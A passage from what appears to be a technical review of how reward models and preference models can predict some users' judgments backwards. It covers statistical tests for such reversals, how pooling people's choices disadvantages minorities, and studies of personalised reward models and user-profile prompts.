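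### Judging AI safety proposals

Leading models also score close to 50% when predicting which of two research proposals an expert prefers. For *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 AI safety research proposals. Ten experienced researchers scored the proposals from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The benchmark consists of 92 pairs of proposals. In each pair, one researcher had scored the two proposals at least two points apart and reported strong confidence in both scores. The correct answer is the proposal that researcher scored higher.

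Baig and colleagues estimate that other researchers would agree with these answers 77% of the time. They based the estimate on researchers who had scored the same proposals but had not discussed them with the person who supplied the answer. Agreement was only 53% before the discussions and the selection of clear preferences.

To differ from chance at the 5% level on 92 independent pairs, a model must get at least 56 right or at most 36, so a score below 50% is only notable if it is also below about 40%. None of the 19 models reached either threshold. The best, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the answers on 60% of pairs (about 55 pairs, p = 0.08), and the worst, Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 41% (about 38 pairs, p = 0.12). Six other models also scored below 50%, between 45% and 49%.

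The binomial test overstates the evidence for a reversal here, because the 92 pairs contain only 50 different proposals. Four of the proposals appear in ten pairs each, so a model that misjudges one of them can get all ten of its pairs wrong. A better test would repeatedly resample the proposals instead of the pairs and measure how much the score varies.

Removing the pairs that include those four proposals leaves 52, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's score on them falls to 27%. The p-value is about 0.13%, which remains significant after a correction for 19 models. But the remaining pairs still share some proposals, and this is one of several subsets the researchers examined, so it would be worth repeating the test on new proposals before concluding that Gemini judges proposals backwards.

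The benchmark provides better evidence of a partial reversal. Opus 4.6 wrote each proposal in response to a question about AI safety, and in 18 of the 92 pairs both proposals answered the same question. On these pairs, 16 of the 19 models scored below 50% when they could see the question. Fable 5 scored 31%, and Claude Opus 5 scored 22% (four out of 18). Most of these scores are not individually significant, and with only 18 pairs the models could easily have made the same mistakes.

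Baig and colleagues looked for a cause by hiding the question from the models. The scores of five leading models on these pairs rose by 17 points on average, while their average score on the other pairs stayed the same. The researchers who scored the proposals were told not to focus on how well a proposal answered its question. The models had the same instructions but often based their choices on that anyway. This experiment is more useful to developers than another significance test would be, because it identifies the quality that the models overvalued and a way to reduce the problem.

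TASTE is also closer to a test of individuals than WritingPreferenceBench is, because each correct answer comes from one researcher. Six researchers supplied the 92 answers, and one supplied 38 of them, but the overall score combines all six. Suppose a model agreed with the researcher who supplied 38 answers on only 10 of them, and with the other five researchers on 38 of their 54. It would predict the first researcher backwards and the others well, but its overall score would be 52%.

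### How many comparisons one person needs

To test for a reversal in one person, a developer needs that person's own choices between pairs of answers, and enough of them. The usual approximation for the number of comparisons is:

n = ((0.98 + 0.84 × √(p(1 − p))) / (0.5 − p))²

Here p is the person's true agreement rate with the preference model. The 0.98 sets the significance threshold at 5%, and the 0.84 gives the test 80% power, so it detects four out of five people with that agreement rate.

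| True agreement rate | Comparisons needed | Result that counts as a reversal |
|---|---|---|
| 45% | 783 | 363 or fewer agreements |
| 40% | 194 | 82 or fewer |
| 30% | 47 | 16 or fewer |
| 20% | 20 | 5 or fewer |

Halving the distance between the true rate and 50% roughly quadruples the number of comparisons needed to detect a reversal. Few people would judge 194 pairs of answers to get a better assistant, let alone 783, so in practice a direct test can detect only strong reversals. With 60 pairs, the story study had 80% power to detect a true rate of about 32% or lower.

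Careless choices make a reversal harder to detect. If they raise someone's agreement rate from 30% to 38%, detecting the reversal takes about 134 comparisons instead of 47.

Partial reversals take even more comparisons to detect. If the model reverses a person's judgments in only one genre, all 47 comparisons must come from that genre. If that genre makes up a fifth of the person's questions, a developer who relies on ordinary use would need about 235 comparisons to get those 47.

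A reversal is easier to detect with pairs that the preference model scores very differently. For someone with a signed trust coefficient of −1, the agreement rate is 45% when the scores differ by 0.2 and 12% when they differ by 2. Detecting the reversal would take nearly 800 comparisons in the first case and about a dozen in the second. However, pairs with large score gaps may not be typical, and a person may disagree with the model about extreme answers but not about ordinary ones.

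Developers should also randomise which answer appears first. Someone who always clicks the left-hand answer will look reversed if the higher-scored answer is usually on the right. Each comparison should use new answers where possible, to avoid the overlap that weakens TASTE.

The developer should fix the number of comparisons in advance. If no difference from chance exists, someone who checks the results five times at equal intervals and stops at the first significant one will still find a difference about 14% of the time, instead of 5%.

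### Testing a thousand users

Suppose a developer tests 1,000 users, and the preference model performs at chance for all of them. At the usual threshold, about 50 will have significant results, and about 25 of those will look reversed. Testing each user separately in eight genres would produce about 200 false reversals.

Most users who look reversed by chance have a true agreement rate near 50%, so the number of false alarms depends on how many such users there are. Users whose choices the model predicts well are very unlikely to look reversed by chance. With 47 comparisons, someone with a true agreement rate of 65% would have 16 or fewer agreements only about once in 100,000 tries.

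Suppose the model agrees with 50 users 30% of the time and is at chance for another 950, and each user judges 47 pairs. The usual threshold would flag about 39 of the 50 reversed users, but also about 19 of the others. (It would flag 19 rather than 24 because agreements come in whole numbers, which makes the test slightly stricter than 5%.) About a third of the flagged users would receive a correction they don't need.

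The Bonferroni correction would remove nearly all the false alarms, but it would flag only about 7% of the reversed users, because a user would have to agree with the model on nine or fewer of the 47 pairs to be flagged.

False-discovery control is less strict: it limits the expected share of false alarms among flagged users instead of trying to prevent even one. In the standard method, by the statisticians Yoav Benjamini and Yosef Hochberg, the developer ranks users by p-value, smallest first. A user's p-value is the probability that someone at chance would agree with the model as rarely as that user did. To keep the expected share of false alarms to 10%, the developer sets a limit of 0.1 × 1/1,000 for the first p-value, 0.1 × 2/1,000 for the second, and so on. The developer then finds the last user on the list whose p-value is within their limit, and flags that user and everyone ranked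 before them.

In the mixed group, the cut-off would typically fall at 13 agreements out of 47. The developer would flag about 23 users, one or two of them wrongly, but would miss more than half of the reversed users.

Retesting works better. The developer first applies the ordinary threshold, then asks the 58 flagged users to judge another 47 pairs each. About 30 of the 39 reversed users would be flagged again, along with, on average, fewer than one of the 19 others.

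| Method | Reversed users found, out of 50 | False alarms, out of 950 | Total comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual 5% threshold | 39 | 19 | 47,000 |
| Bonferroni correction | 3 | 0 | 47,000 |
| False-discovery control at 10% | 22 | 1–2 | 47,000 |
| Usual threshold, then a retest | 30 | 0–1 | 49,700 |

The retest must use fresh comparisons. People are selected for it partly because of bad luck in the first round, and reanalysing the same choices would only reproduce that luck. A user who is really at chance will on average score about 50% in the second round, however low their first score was. Because the selection biases first-round scores downward, the second round alone gives a fairer estimate of how strong a reversal is than the two rounds combined.

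### Asking the same question twice

A retest on new pairs shows whether a low agreement rate persists, and repeating some of the old pairs shows how firmly the person holds each preference. Repeating pairs matters most for a user whose agreement rate is near 50%, who may be indifferent or may have firm tastes that the model does not measure. If the user nearly always repeats their choices, the 50% may also be an average of good predictions in one genre and reversed predictions in another.

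When repeating a pair, the developer should swap the order of the answers, so that someone who always clicks on the left contradicts their earlier choice every time instead of looking perfectly consistent. Order also affects language models. In TASTE, swapping the two proposals moved models' stated probabilities by as much as 25 points, so Baig and colleagues averaged the results for both orders.

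Twenty repeated pairs measure a person's consistency only to within about 20 percentage points. That is enough to distinguish someone who chooses at random from someone who almost always repeats their choices, but not to detect smaller differences. The repeats should not count as extra comparisons in the test for a reversal, since they largely record the same preferences a second time.

### Adjusting an extreme result

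Most users will never judge enough pairs to establish whether the model predicts their judgments backwards, but a developer may still want the best available estimate of each person's agreement rate. Suppose a user agrees with the model on 6 of 20 pairs, or 30%. If the model agrees with most people more than half the time, such a low result from so few pairs is probably partly bad luck. Statisticians therefore move the estimate towards the average across users, a method called shrinkage.

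A common way to estimate a user's true rate of agreement with the model is to start with a beta distribution, a flexible curve between 0 and 1, that describes the true rates across users. In a Beta(13, 7) distribution, the average rate is 13/20, or 65%, and about 8% of users have a true rate below 50%. Starting from this distribution has the same effect as having already seen the user agree with the model 13 times and disagree 7 times. If the user then agrees 6 times and disagrees 14 times, the totals are 19 agreements and 21 disagreements, and the estimate is 19/40, or 47.5%.

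The probability of a reversal, meaning that this user's true rate is below 50%, is about 63%. With more data, the starting distribution matters less. If the user had agreed on 30 of 100 pairs, the estimate would be 43/120, or 36%, and the probability of a reversal would be above 99%.

Shrinkage also depends on the shape of the starting distribution, which the developer usually has to estimate from other users' choices. Under a Beta(13, 7) distribution, which has a single peak, people with very low rates are rare extremes of one population. Suppose instead that 95% of users have a true rate of 65% and the other 5% have a true rate of 30%. A user who agrees on 6 of 20 pairs would then have an 89% chance of belonging to the lower-rate group, and the best estimate of their rate would be 34%.

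The same 20 choices therefore give 47.5% under one assumption and 34% under the other. The method Raj used pulled the estimates for PRISM raters towards a common average, so they could have understated reversals in this way if the reversed raters formed a small separate group. To check, a developer could collect a few hundred comparisons from each of a random sample of users and see whether their agreement rates form one cluster or two.

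## How pooling people's choices reverses predictions for a minority

A model trained on pooled choices can predict some people's choices backwards even if the training data contains no mistakes. A group that reliably wants the opposite of what most others want is enough to cause this.

Suppose an assistant can answer a question in detail or briefly. Among its users, 70% choose the detailed answer 80% of the time, and the other 30% choose the short answer 80% of the time. The detailed answer then wins 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2, or 62% of all comparisons. A Bradley-Terry model trained on these choices scores the detailed answer 0.49 higher than the short one, which corresponds to a 62% probability of choosing the detailed answer.

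| Group | Share of users | How often they choose the detailed answer | Model's prediction | Agreement rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | 70% | 80% | 62% | 80% |
| Minority | 30% | 20% | 62% | 20% |
| Everyone | 100% | 62% | 62% | 62% |

The prediction is exactly right for the population as a whole but wrong for both groups. The error does the majority little harm, because the model still favours the answer they usually choose.

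More data of the same kind makes the minority's reversal more certain. With ten comparisons, the short answer has about a 13% chance of winning more often than the detailed one. With 100 comparisons the chance falls to about 0.5%, and with 1,000 it is practically zero. A larger model would not fix the reversal either, because its input doesn't include who is choosing.

Developers often collect several judgments on each pair and train only on the majority's choice, which makes the minority's preferences even less visible in the training data. With three random users per pair, the detailed answer would be the majority's choice 68% of the time, and with 101 users, more than 99% of the time.

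Pooling can also reverse predictions for the majority. If the 70% chose the detailed answer only 60% of the time and the 30% chose the short one 90% of the time, the detailed answer would win just 45% of comparisons. The model would favour the short answer and agree with the majority only 40% of the time. In the original example, the short answer would also win if each member of the minority judged three times as many pairs as everyone else, because training gives every choice equal weight, regardless of who made it.

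Real groups rarely disagree about everything, so pooling is more likely to reverse predictions for a minority only on some questions, such as those about length, than on all of them.

### What a pooled score measures

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects people's choices but is missing from the model's input, such as who is choosing or which instructions they received. The paper proves that Bradley-Terry training on pooled choices ranks answers by their Borda count, a rule from voting theory that scores each answer by the average probability that it beats another. The proof assumes unlimited data, equally frequent comparisons of every pair, and a model that can give any answer any score.

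When there are only two answers, the one that wins more comparisons gets the higher score, but when there are more, their scores also depend on how they compare with the other answers. Suppose the developer adds two sloppier versions of the short answer. The majority likes the detailed answer best, then the short one, then the sloppy ones. The minority ranks them in the same order, except that it puts the detailed answer last. Everyone still follows their own ranking 80% of the time.

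| Answer | Against detailed | Against short | Against sloppy 1 | Against sloppy 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed | – | 62% | 62% | 62% | 62% |
| Short | 38% | – | 80% | 80% | 66% |
| Sloppy 1 | 38% | 20% | – | 80% | 46% |
| Sloppy 2 | 38% | 20% | 20% | – | 26% |

The short answer now gets the highest score, although it still loses 62% of its direct comparisons with the detailed answer. On that pair, the model now predicts the majority's choice backwards instead of the minority's, even though nobody's tastes have changed. Real training data compare only a few answers to each question, so the effect is unlikely to be this clear-cut, but the choice of candidate answers can affect whose judgments the model reverses.

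Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that the rule also rewards strategic voting. In this example, the majority could return the detailed answer to first place by pretending to like the short answer least.

An answer's Borda count can also be read as its average percentile in people's rankings of all the alternatives. This explains why a minority with a lot at stake can lose. In the paper's hypothetical example, a chatbot advises high school students on college admissions and learns from their feedback. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students.

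Suppose 20% of the students rank an answer about the grant at the 99th percentile and the other 80% rank it at the 30th. Its average rank is about the 44th percentile, so training would push it below most other answers. No answer can rank above the 100th percentile, even if the grant might decide whether a student can afford college.

The researchers also proved that no method can always recover the average benefit of each answer from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data. A comparison shows which answer someone prefers, but not how much more it benefits them. Pooling still ranks the answers correctly when hidden context acts like random noise with the same distribution for every answer.

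### Scores for answers that people disagree about

When people disagree about which of two answers is better, a model could at least give the answers similar scores, but the reward models of 2024 mostly did not. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) examined MultiPref, which has four annotators per pair of answers, and HelpSteer2, which has three to five. After setting aside pairs on which everyone saw a tie or only a slight difference, they found that annotators disagreed about the better answer on 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs.

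Most of these disagreements were not mistakes. The researchers read samples of the contested pairs and noted the likely causes, often more than one per pair. Length or level of detail was a likely cause in 38% of the MultiPref sample and 44% of the HelpSteer2 sample, while errors in the answers were a likely cause in 14% and 24%, respectively.

They then trained reward models and compared the score gaps. One model, trained on combined HelpSteer2 ratings, gave an average gap of 1.57 for pairs on which annotators agreed, 1.34 for pairs on which they had strong, opposite preferences, and 0.86 for pairs that most of them saw as a tie. The model therefore scored pairs with strong disagreement more like pairs with agreement than like ties.

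The researchers also measured how often a strongly contested pair had a smaller score gap than another randomly chosen pair. The ordinary reward models scored between 40% and 49%, below the 50% expected from guessing. Training on every annotator's choice instead of the majority's made the Bradley-Terry models less confident overall, but no better at recognising contested pairs in MultiPref.

An LLM judge did no better on MultiPref, where it named a winner in 74% of the pairs annotators disagreed on and 73% of those they agreed on. In some of the contested pairs, one answer complied with a sensitive request and the other refused. The judge favoured the complying answer in 68% of these pairs and the refusal in 18%, so its predictions on such requests would probably be backwards for someone who consistently prefers refusals. But the study compared pairs rather than people, so it doesn't show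 whether the judge disagreed with the same annotators each time.

One remedy is to predict a range of scores for each answer. Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed a model that outputs an average and a variance, and tested it on a dataset in which annotators had judged some pairs on helpfulness and others on harmlessness. The model's input did not specify which criterion applied. The answers explained a 0.89 share of the variation for helpfulness alone and 0.77 for harmlessness alone, but only 0.53 when the researchers combined the two kinds of pairs, which showed that the input was missing information.

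The method did less well when Zhang and colleagues tested it on disagreements between annotators. It predicted the annotators' choices only 53% of the time on MultiPref and 57% on HelpSteer2, compared with 65% to 68% for ordinary Bradley-Terry models. The researchers' version, which also learned from ties and from how strongly annotators preferred an answer, matched the ordinary models' accuracy. But it gave the strongly contested pair the higher disagreement score only 62% of the time on MultiPref and 58% on HelpSteer2.

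*Beyond the Binary* (Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues, 2024) tried to make the gap between two answers' scores reflect how divided people are. Three annotators estimated how many people out of ten would prefer each answer in 150 pairs. An ordinary reward model's predictions correlated with these estimates at 0.80 when the question had a single correct answer, but at 0.57 when several answers could be correct.

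The researchers then had Llama 3 70B judge each training pair ten times, as a stand-in for ten people. They trained for a larger score gap on pairs where its verdicts were more one-sided. The correlation for questions with several correct answers rose to 0.63. This is a modest gain on a small test, and ten verdicts from one language model may not vary as ten people's would.

These methods can make a model less overconfident, but they don't correct a reversal. In the 70/30 example, a model that captures exactly how divided people are will predict 62% for the detailed answer and still rank it first for everyone. Knowing that a pair is contested is still useful, because the developer can then ask the user or choose an answer that neither group dislikes.

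### Simulated users with rare tastes

A model needs information about a user to tell which side they are on. Personalised reward models have this information, but they can still fail people with unusual tastes. *PAFO* (Zhao, Ni and colleagues, 2026) measured this failure using simulated users whose tastes were set in advance.

In their first dataset, DSP, each question has five answers in different styles. Of 500 simulated users, 60% prefer the academic style, 25% the business style, and 5% each the entertainment, literary and plain styles. A user always picks the answer in the style they prefer over a randomly chosen alternative. The researchers define the minority as the 15% of users who prefer one of the three rare styles.

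The second dataset, Personal-LLM, has eight answers to each question and 100 simulated users. Ten existing reward models score the answers, and each user's taste is a weighted mix of these scores, usually dominated by one model. Each test pair contains a user's highest-scoring and lowest-scoring answers to a question. For each user, the researchers calculated how often the other 99 would make the same choices, and they counted the 15 users with the lowest agreement as the minority.

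The table gives agreement rates for a pooled Bradley-Terry model and several personalised ones. VPL and GPO infer a user's tastes from past choices, while P-RLHF learns a separate set of numbers for each user.

| Model | DSP minority | DSP majority | Personal-LLM minority | Personal-LLM majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled Bradley-Terry | 31.5% | 78.8% | 56.7% | 87.9% |
| VPL | 30.9% | 77.2% | 50.3% | 86.7% |
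| GPO | 33.7% | 78.2% | 34.0% | 88.8% |
| P-RLHF | 69.7% | 78.4% | 70.3% | 89.3% |
| P-RLHF, minority reweighted | 72.7% | 76.4% | 73.3% | 90.1% |
| PAFO | 74.5% | 78.7% | 75.0% | 91.1% |

Four of the minority averages are well below 50%, and noisy choices can't explain them because the simulated users never choose by mistake. The pooled model, VPL and GPO all predicted the minority's choices backwards on DSP, and GPO also did so on Personal-LLM. VPL was at chance for the Personal-LLM minority. The other minority averages are above 50% but lower than the majority's.

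These are group averages, but accuracy must also have been below 50% for some individual users. The pooled model's 31.5% on DSP is an average over 75 minority users with the same number of pairs each, and it could not be that low unless accuracy was below 50% for at least 28 of them.

A model that had learned only how popular each style is would do about as badly. For someone who likes literary answers, half the alternatives are academic or business answers, and the model would get all of those pairs wrong. It would be at chance on pairs with the other two rare styles, so it would agree with that person 25% of the time overall. It would also be wrong about business users whenever a business answer was paired with an academic one. The paper counts business users in the majority, so the majority's average could hide this partial reversal.

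PAFO, the researchers' own method, trains a personalised model in three stages:

1. It trains a model like P-RLHF on everyone's choices, with some of each user's past favourites as additional input. This model mostly learns the majority's tastes.
2. It makes copies of the model and trains each one further on the choices of a single minority group. These copies become specialists.
3. It starts a final model from one of the minority specialists and trains it on everyone's choices. For each pair, the final model also learns to match the probability given by the specialist for that user's group.

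The developer needs to know each user's group during training, but not when using the final model.

The specialists are needed because they fit the minority much better, but they can't replace the general model. On DSP, further training on minority data alone raised the minority's agreement rate to 82.7% but cut the majority's from 78.4% to 49.4%. With the final model, the minority's rate rises by less, and the majority's stays where it was.

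The researchers emphasise that PAFO improves on the pooled model by 43 points for the DSP minority. But P-RLHF accounts for 38 of those points, so most of the improvement comes from giving the model a usable record of who each user is. Giving minority choices 10% to 30% more weight in training adds another three points. On Personal-LLM, PAFO predicts only five more of the minority's 300 test pairs correctly than this reweighting does. PAFO's advantage is clearer for the DSP majority, whose agreement rate falls by two points under reweighting.

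These results show that pooling can produce reversals and that the reversals persist in some personalised models. They can't show how often this happens to real people, because the researchers chose the size of the minority and made its tastes perfectly consistent. Real people also don't belong to neatly labelled groups. The final model had already trained on 20 choices from each person in the test, which it wouldn't have for a new user.

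### Lower accuracy on African American Language

A reward model can also do worse for a group without predicting its judgments backwards. In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) tested 17 reward models on African American Language, a variety of English spoken by many Black people in the United States and Canada. They took 1,843 questions, each with a preferred and a rejected answer, and used software to translate the questions and answers from mainstream English into African American Language.

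All 17 models did worse on the translated text, by four percentage points on average, and the drop was statistically significant for 12 of them. The lowest agreement rate was still about 64%, so none of the models showed an overall reversal.

The models' scores for the dialect itself may be partly reversed. When the question was in African American Language, all 17 models gave higher average scores to answers in mainstream English than to the same answers in African American Language. This would be backwards for a user who wants the assistant to reply in their own dialect. But the researchers did not ask speakers which they preferred, and they cite a study in which speakers rated a chatbot that used the dialect as less trustworthy and less suited to its role. A developer who assumed that every speaker wanted answers in the dialect could reverse the predictions for speakers who prefer mainstream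 English.

The translations also limit what the study shows. The researchers assumed that people would still prefer the same answers after translation, and unnatural wording may have caused some of the drop. When they compared about 2,400 human-written texts with mainstream English versions, six models scored the mainstream versions higher on average, and eleven scored them lower, some only slightly.

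The researchers suggest that accuracy drops partly because preference datasets contain so little African American Language. If so, more data from its speakers should help, unlike in the 70/30 example, where more data only confirms the majority's choice.

### How common reversals are among real people

How common reversals are among real users is unknown. No published study seems to both report how often a preference model agrees with each person and test for reversals, even for datasets that identify their raters.

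The closest evidence is Raj's analysis of PRISM, which found only one negative slope after shrinkage. The formula for this adjustment shows how easily it could hide others:

adjusted slope = w × own slope + (1 − w) × average slope

The weight w depends on how precisely a person's ratings determine their slope. For the people with the least informative ratings in PRISM, it is only about 0.2. Suppose the average slope is 1 and one of these people has a slope of −1, the exact opposite. Their adjusted slope would be 0.2 × (−1) + 0.8 × 1, or +0.6, so they would appear to share the average person's preferences, only slightly less strongly. Their adjusted slope would be negative only if w were above 0.5.

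The adjustment is sensible for predicting ratings, and it improved predictions for 72% of people but worsened them for the other 28%. Raj recommends checking minority raters separately when decisions depend on rare, extreme cases. Demographic data would probably not help identify these raters, because six characteristics, including age, education and political orientation, had no significant relationship with people's slopes after correction for multiple tests.

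Noise is another obstacle. Ghafouri and colleagues found 44 cases in which a PRISM rater gave the same answer, from the same model to the same prompt, two scores 15 to 90 points apart. They were looking for inconsistencies, so the 44 cases don't show how common such inconsistencies are, but a few could easily change the sign of a slope based on six or seven ratings.

PRISM also makes it hard to separate a person's tastes from the questions they asked. *Whose Gold?* (2026) notes that no two PRISM annotators rated the same item. If a model's predictions match someone's choices only 40% of the time, that person may have unusual tastes or may have asked about topics on which the model predicts everyone's choices poorly.

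Other datasets have too few choices per person to detect a reversal. After exclusions, *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* had 821 judgments from 87 people, or about nine each, fewer than the 47 needed to detect even a strong reversal.

Some reversals may never appear in the data because people weren't offered the answer they wanted. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 15,000 people in five countries and compared their preferred answers with those of 21 language models. In English, the models' answers matched the values of only 41% of people. When a model wrote four answers to the same question, at least one reflected traditional values only 15% of the time, on average. Someone who would always choose such an answer might seem indifferent when none of the four reflects those values.

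The researchers widened the choice of answers by asking one model for four that represent different values, which raised the share of sets with a traditional answer to 60%. They used this approach to collect Community Alignment, a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons. Many annotators judged several conversations, and at least ten people judged each of about 2,600 sets of answers.

This overlap allows a better estimate of prevalence. Researchers could separate unusual tastes from difficult questions by comparing each person's agreement rate with that of others who judged the same answers. They could then use new pairs to retest the people with the lowest rates.

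## Reward models that treated the same described user in opposite ways

A pooled model can predict a minority's choices backwards because its input contains nothing about the person asking. The simplest fix is to add a description of that person to the prompt, which requires no new training. This only works if the description moves the scores in the right direction, and the same description can move different reward models' scores in opposite directions.

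### Seven versions of each prompt

In *Beyond Fixed Psychological Personas*, Harry, Ngong and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o answer 127 questions without any information about the user. Seventy-seven came from public opinion surveys, and 50 were everyday dilemmas, such as whether to lend money to relatives who may not pay it back. Three reward models (ArmoRM, DeBERTa and Skywork) then scored each answer under seven conditions. In one, the prompt contained only the question, and in the other six it began with a psychological profile of the user.

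The researchers created the profiles by using GPT-4o to estimate the personality, values, motivation and attitude to risk expressed in 5,001 Reddit posts, then sorting the posts into six types. The distressed-vulnerable type is anxious, has little confidence and wants reassurance, while the driven-assertive type is calm and ambitious and wants concrete steps. Each profile was a card listing scores, such as neuroticism out of 5, followed by guidance on emotional expression, communication style and decisions.

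The researchers argue that the score should stay the same because the answer does. They compare this to evaluating a teacher, who should not get a lower rating for having struggling students. But all three reward models gave the same answer different scores.

| Profile in the prompt | ArmoRM | Skywork | DeBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distressed-vulnerable | +0.76 | −1.12 | −1.08 |
| Driven-assertive | +0.31 | −1.02 | −1.11 |
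| Self-actualised | +0.77 | −1.09 | −0.91 |
| Supportive-conventional | +0.58 | −1.02 | −0.90 |
| Nonconformist-sceptical | +0.71 | −1.07 | −0.89 |
| Risk-seeking-detached | +0.61 | −1.12 | −1.16 |

These numbers are values of Cohen's d, the change in average score from the no-profile condition divided by the standard deviation of the scores. If the scores are normally distributed, an average answer scored with the distressed profile would score higher than about 78% of answers scored without a profile by ArmoRM, but only about 13% by Skywork.

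The seven conditions explained between 7% and 30% of the variance in scores, depending on the model. The share was much larger for the dilemmas (22% for ArmoRM, 38% for Skywork and 60% for DeBERTa) than for the survey questions (3%, 6% and 23%).

Within each model, all six profiles moved the scores in the same direction. Harry and colleagues emphasise distressed users, describing them as the most favoured by ArmoRM and the most penalised by Skywork, but ArmoRM raised its scores just as much for self-actualised users, and Skywork lowered its scores just as much for risk-seeking ones. A rough calculation from the table, assuming equally spread scores in every condition, suggests that whether a profile was present, regardless of which one, accounts for about 99% of the variance between conditions for Skywork, 92% for DeBERTa and 69% for ArmoRM.

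The models may therefore have reacted mainly to an unfamiliar block of text at the start of the prompt. A control card of the same length on an irrelevant topic would have tested this. ArmoRM is a partial exception, because it raised its scores more than twice as much for distressed users as for driven ones.

### What opposite shifts can show

If the scores are predictions of how much distressed users would like these answers, ArmoRM and Skywork can't both be right. The experiment can't show which one is wrong, because no distressed people judged the answers. Both could be wrong, since distressed people might like the answers exactly as much as everyone else does.

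A Bradley-Terry model's predictions depend only on the differences between scores. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that adding the same constant to all the scores for a prompt therefore doesn't change the predictions, even if the constant differs from prompt to prompt. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) proves that such a constant doesn't change the best possible result of RLHF either.

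A profile is part of the prompt, so it could shift every score without affecting a single choice. Suppose a reward model scores a reassuring answer and a brisk one:

| Effect of the profile | Reassuring answer | Brisk answer | Predicted share choosing the reassuring answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| No profile | 2.0 | 1.0 | 73% |
| Raises both scores by 0.8 | 2.8 | 1.8 | 73% |
| Lowers both scores by 1.1 | 0.9 | −0.1 | 73% |
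| Lowers them by 1.6 and 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 38% |

Only the last profile changes which answer the model favours. Harry and colleagues scored one answer per question, so their data can't distinguish this case from a harmless shift. Their results don't justify their warning that an assistant trained with ArmoRM would learn to prioritise vulnerable users and one trained with Skywork would learn to neglect them.

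A uniform shift matters when developers compare scores across prompts. If they keep only training conversations that score above a fixed cut-off, adding user profiles to the prompts would lead them to discard more of the profiled users' conversations when scoring with Skywork, and fewer when scoring with ArmoRM.

*PersonaFeedback* (Tao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) tested how models from the same two families choose between answers for an invented person. Nine evaluators chose the answer that was more helpful and better suited to that person. With the person's description in the prompt, a Skywork model agreed with the majority of the evaluators 74.4% of the time and ArmoRM agreed 64.8% of the time, so neither was backwards overall. But when the question was specific to the person and one answer clearly suited them better, ArmoRM agreed only 54.2% of the time, compared with 74.7% for Skywork.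 These are averages over 200 invented people, so either model could still have been backwards for some of them.

### Whether the score should depend on who is asking

Requiring identical answers to get identical scores makes sense for arithmetic, but not for advice. Harry and colleagues designed their 50 dilemmas so that anxious and confident users would need different guidance. One answer can't suit both equally well, so a reward model that accurately predicted their preferences would have failed the test.

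In *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models* (2024), Pitis, Xiao and colleagues argue that most comparisons depend on unstated context. For example, the better answer to a medical question may depend on whether a doctor is asking. According to *Contextualized Evaluations* (2024), giving evaluators such context raised their agreement with each other by 3 to 10 percentage points and sometimes changed which of two assistants they preferred overall.

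Context can also be a good reason to score the same answer differently. In *Safe for Whom?* (2025), Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues had an LLM judge rate the safety of financial and health advice from 1 to 7. Without information about the user, the judge rated the advice about 5. When it was given a user profile, it rated the same advice 5 to 6 for people in secure circumstances but about 3 for highly vulnerable people, such as those with low incomes, heavy debts or chronic illness. The researchers did not formally check these ratings against human ones, but the pattern is plausible because following the advice is riskier for some people than for others.

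The reward models' scores are harder to defend in this way. ArmoRM scored the same answers higher for all six types of user, although some of these users have opposite needs. Skywork's lower scores could be reasonable if it treated the card as instructions, since GPT-4o wrote the answers without seeing those instructions. But a model that took the profiles into account should also have distinguished between them, and Skywork barely did.

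A better test would check whether a profile makes the reward model's choices more like those of people who fit it. A model would fail if it ignored the profile or if the profile changed its scores in the wrong direction.

### Which groups' opinions reward models favour

Naming a user's demographic group is a shorter way to describe them than giving a psychological profile. *Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) measured how well seven open reward models from 2023 matched the opinions of different groups, then tested whether naming a group improved the match.

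The main data were 493 questions from US opinion surveys, with answers from 60 demographic groups. For each question, Elle had a reward model score every answer option, then converted the scores into percentages with the softmax function, which gives higher-scoring options larger shares. Alignment between the model and a group is 1 minus the distance between their percentages, with the distance scaled so that an alignment of 1 is a perfect match and 0 is the worst possible. For options with a natural order, the distance also depends on how far apart the options are, so a mismatch between "very good" and "very bad" lowers alignment more than one between "very good" and "somewhat good".

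Overall alignment depended mostly on the reward model. On PRISM, the collection of rated conversations, alignment ranged from 0.73 to 0.93. But the ranking of groups by how well they were matched was similar across models, with an average rank correlation of 0.67 between models on the survey questions. The models best matched people from the American South and people with less formal education, and were worse at matching certain religious groups and people with more extreme political views.

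A model can match a group poorly on this measure without reversing the group's preferences. Suppose a model scores three ordered options 0.1, 0 and 0, which softmax converts to about 36%, 32% and 32%. If 90% of a group choose the first option and 5% choose each of the others, the alignment is only 0.59, even though the model and the group favour the same option. The same model's alignment with an evenly divided group would be 0.98. People with extreme views may be more united in their answers, which could explain part of their low alignment.

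### What happened when the prompt named a group

Elle tried three ways of naming a group. The prompt either gave a short self-description ("I was born as a female"), told the model to answer as if it belonged to the group, or included a survey question about the trait with the answer filled in.

None of them reliably improved the match with the named group, and most models did better without any of them. The differences were statistically significant, but the effect sizes were only 0.06 to 0.15, on a scale where 0.1 is conventionally small. Naming the group therefore did not remove most of the error. The study doesn't report whether naming the group reversed the model's preferred answer on individual questions.

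The prompts had more varied effects on stereotypes. The reward models scored three continuations of a sentence about a person, one of which fitted a stereotype, one contradicted it and one was irrelevant. Elle reports that naming a group made two of the models, Beaver and LLM-Blender, more likely to favour the stereotype and made a DeBERTa model less likely to. This suggests that naming a group can change which text a model prefers, and that the direction of the change depends on the model. However, the paper describes its statistical test in two ways. Under one description, the test compares stereotyped with anti-stereotyped choices after the group was named, so some of the difference may have existed before.

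### When a description corrects a reversal

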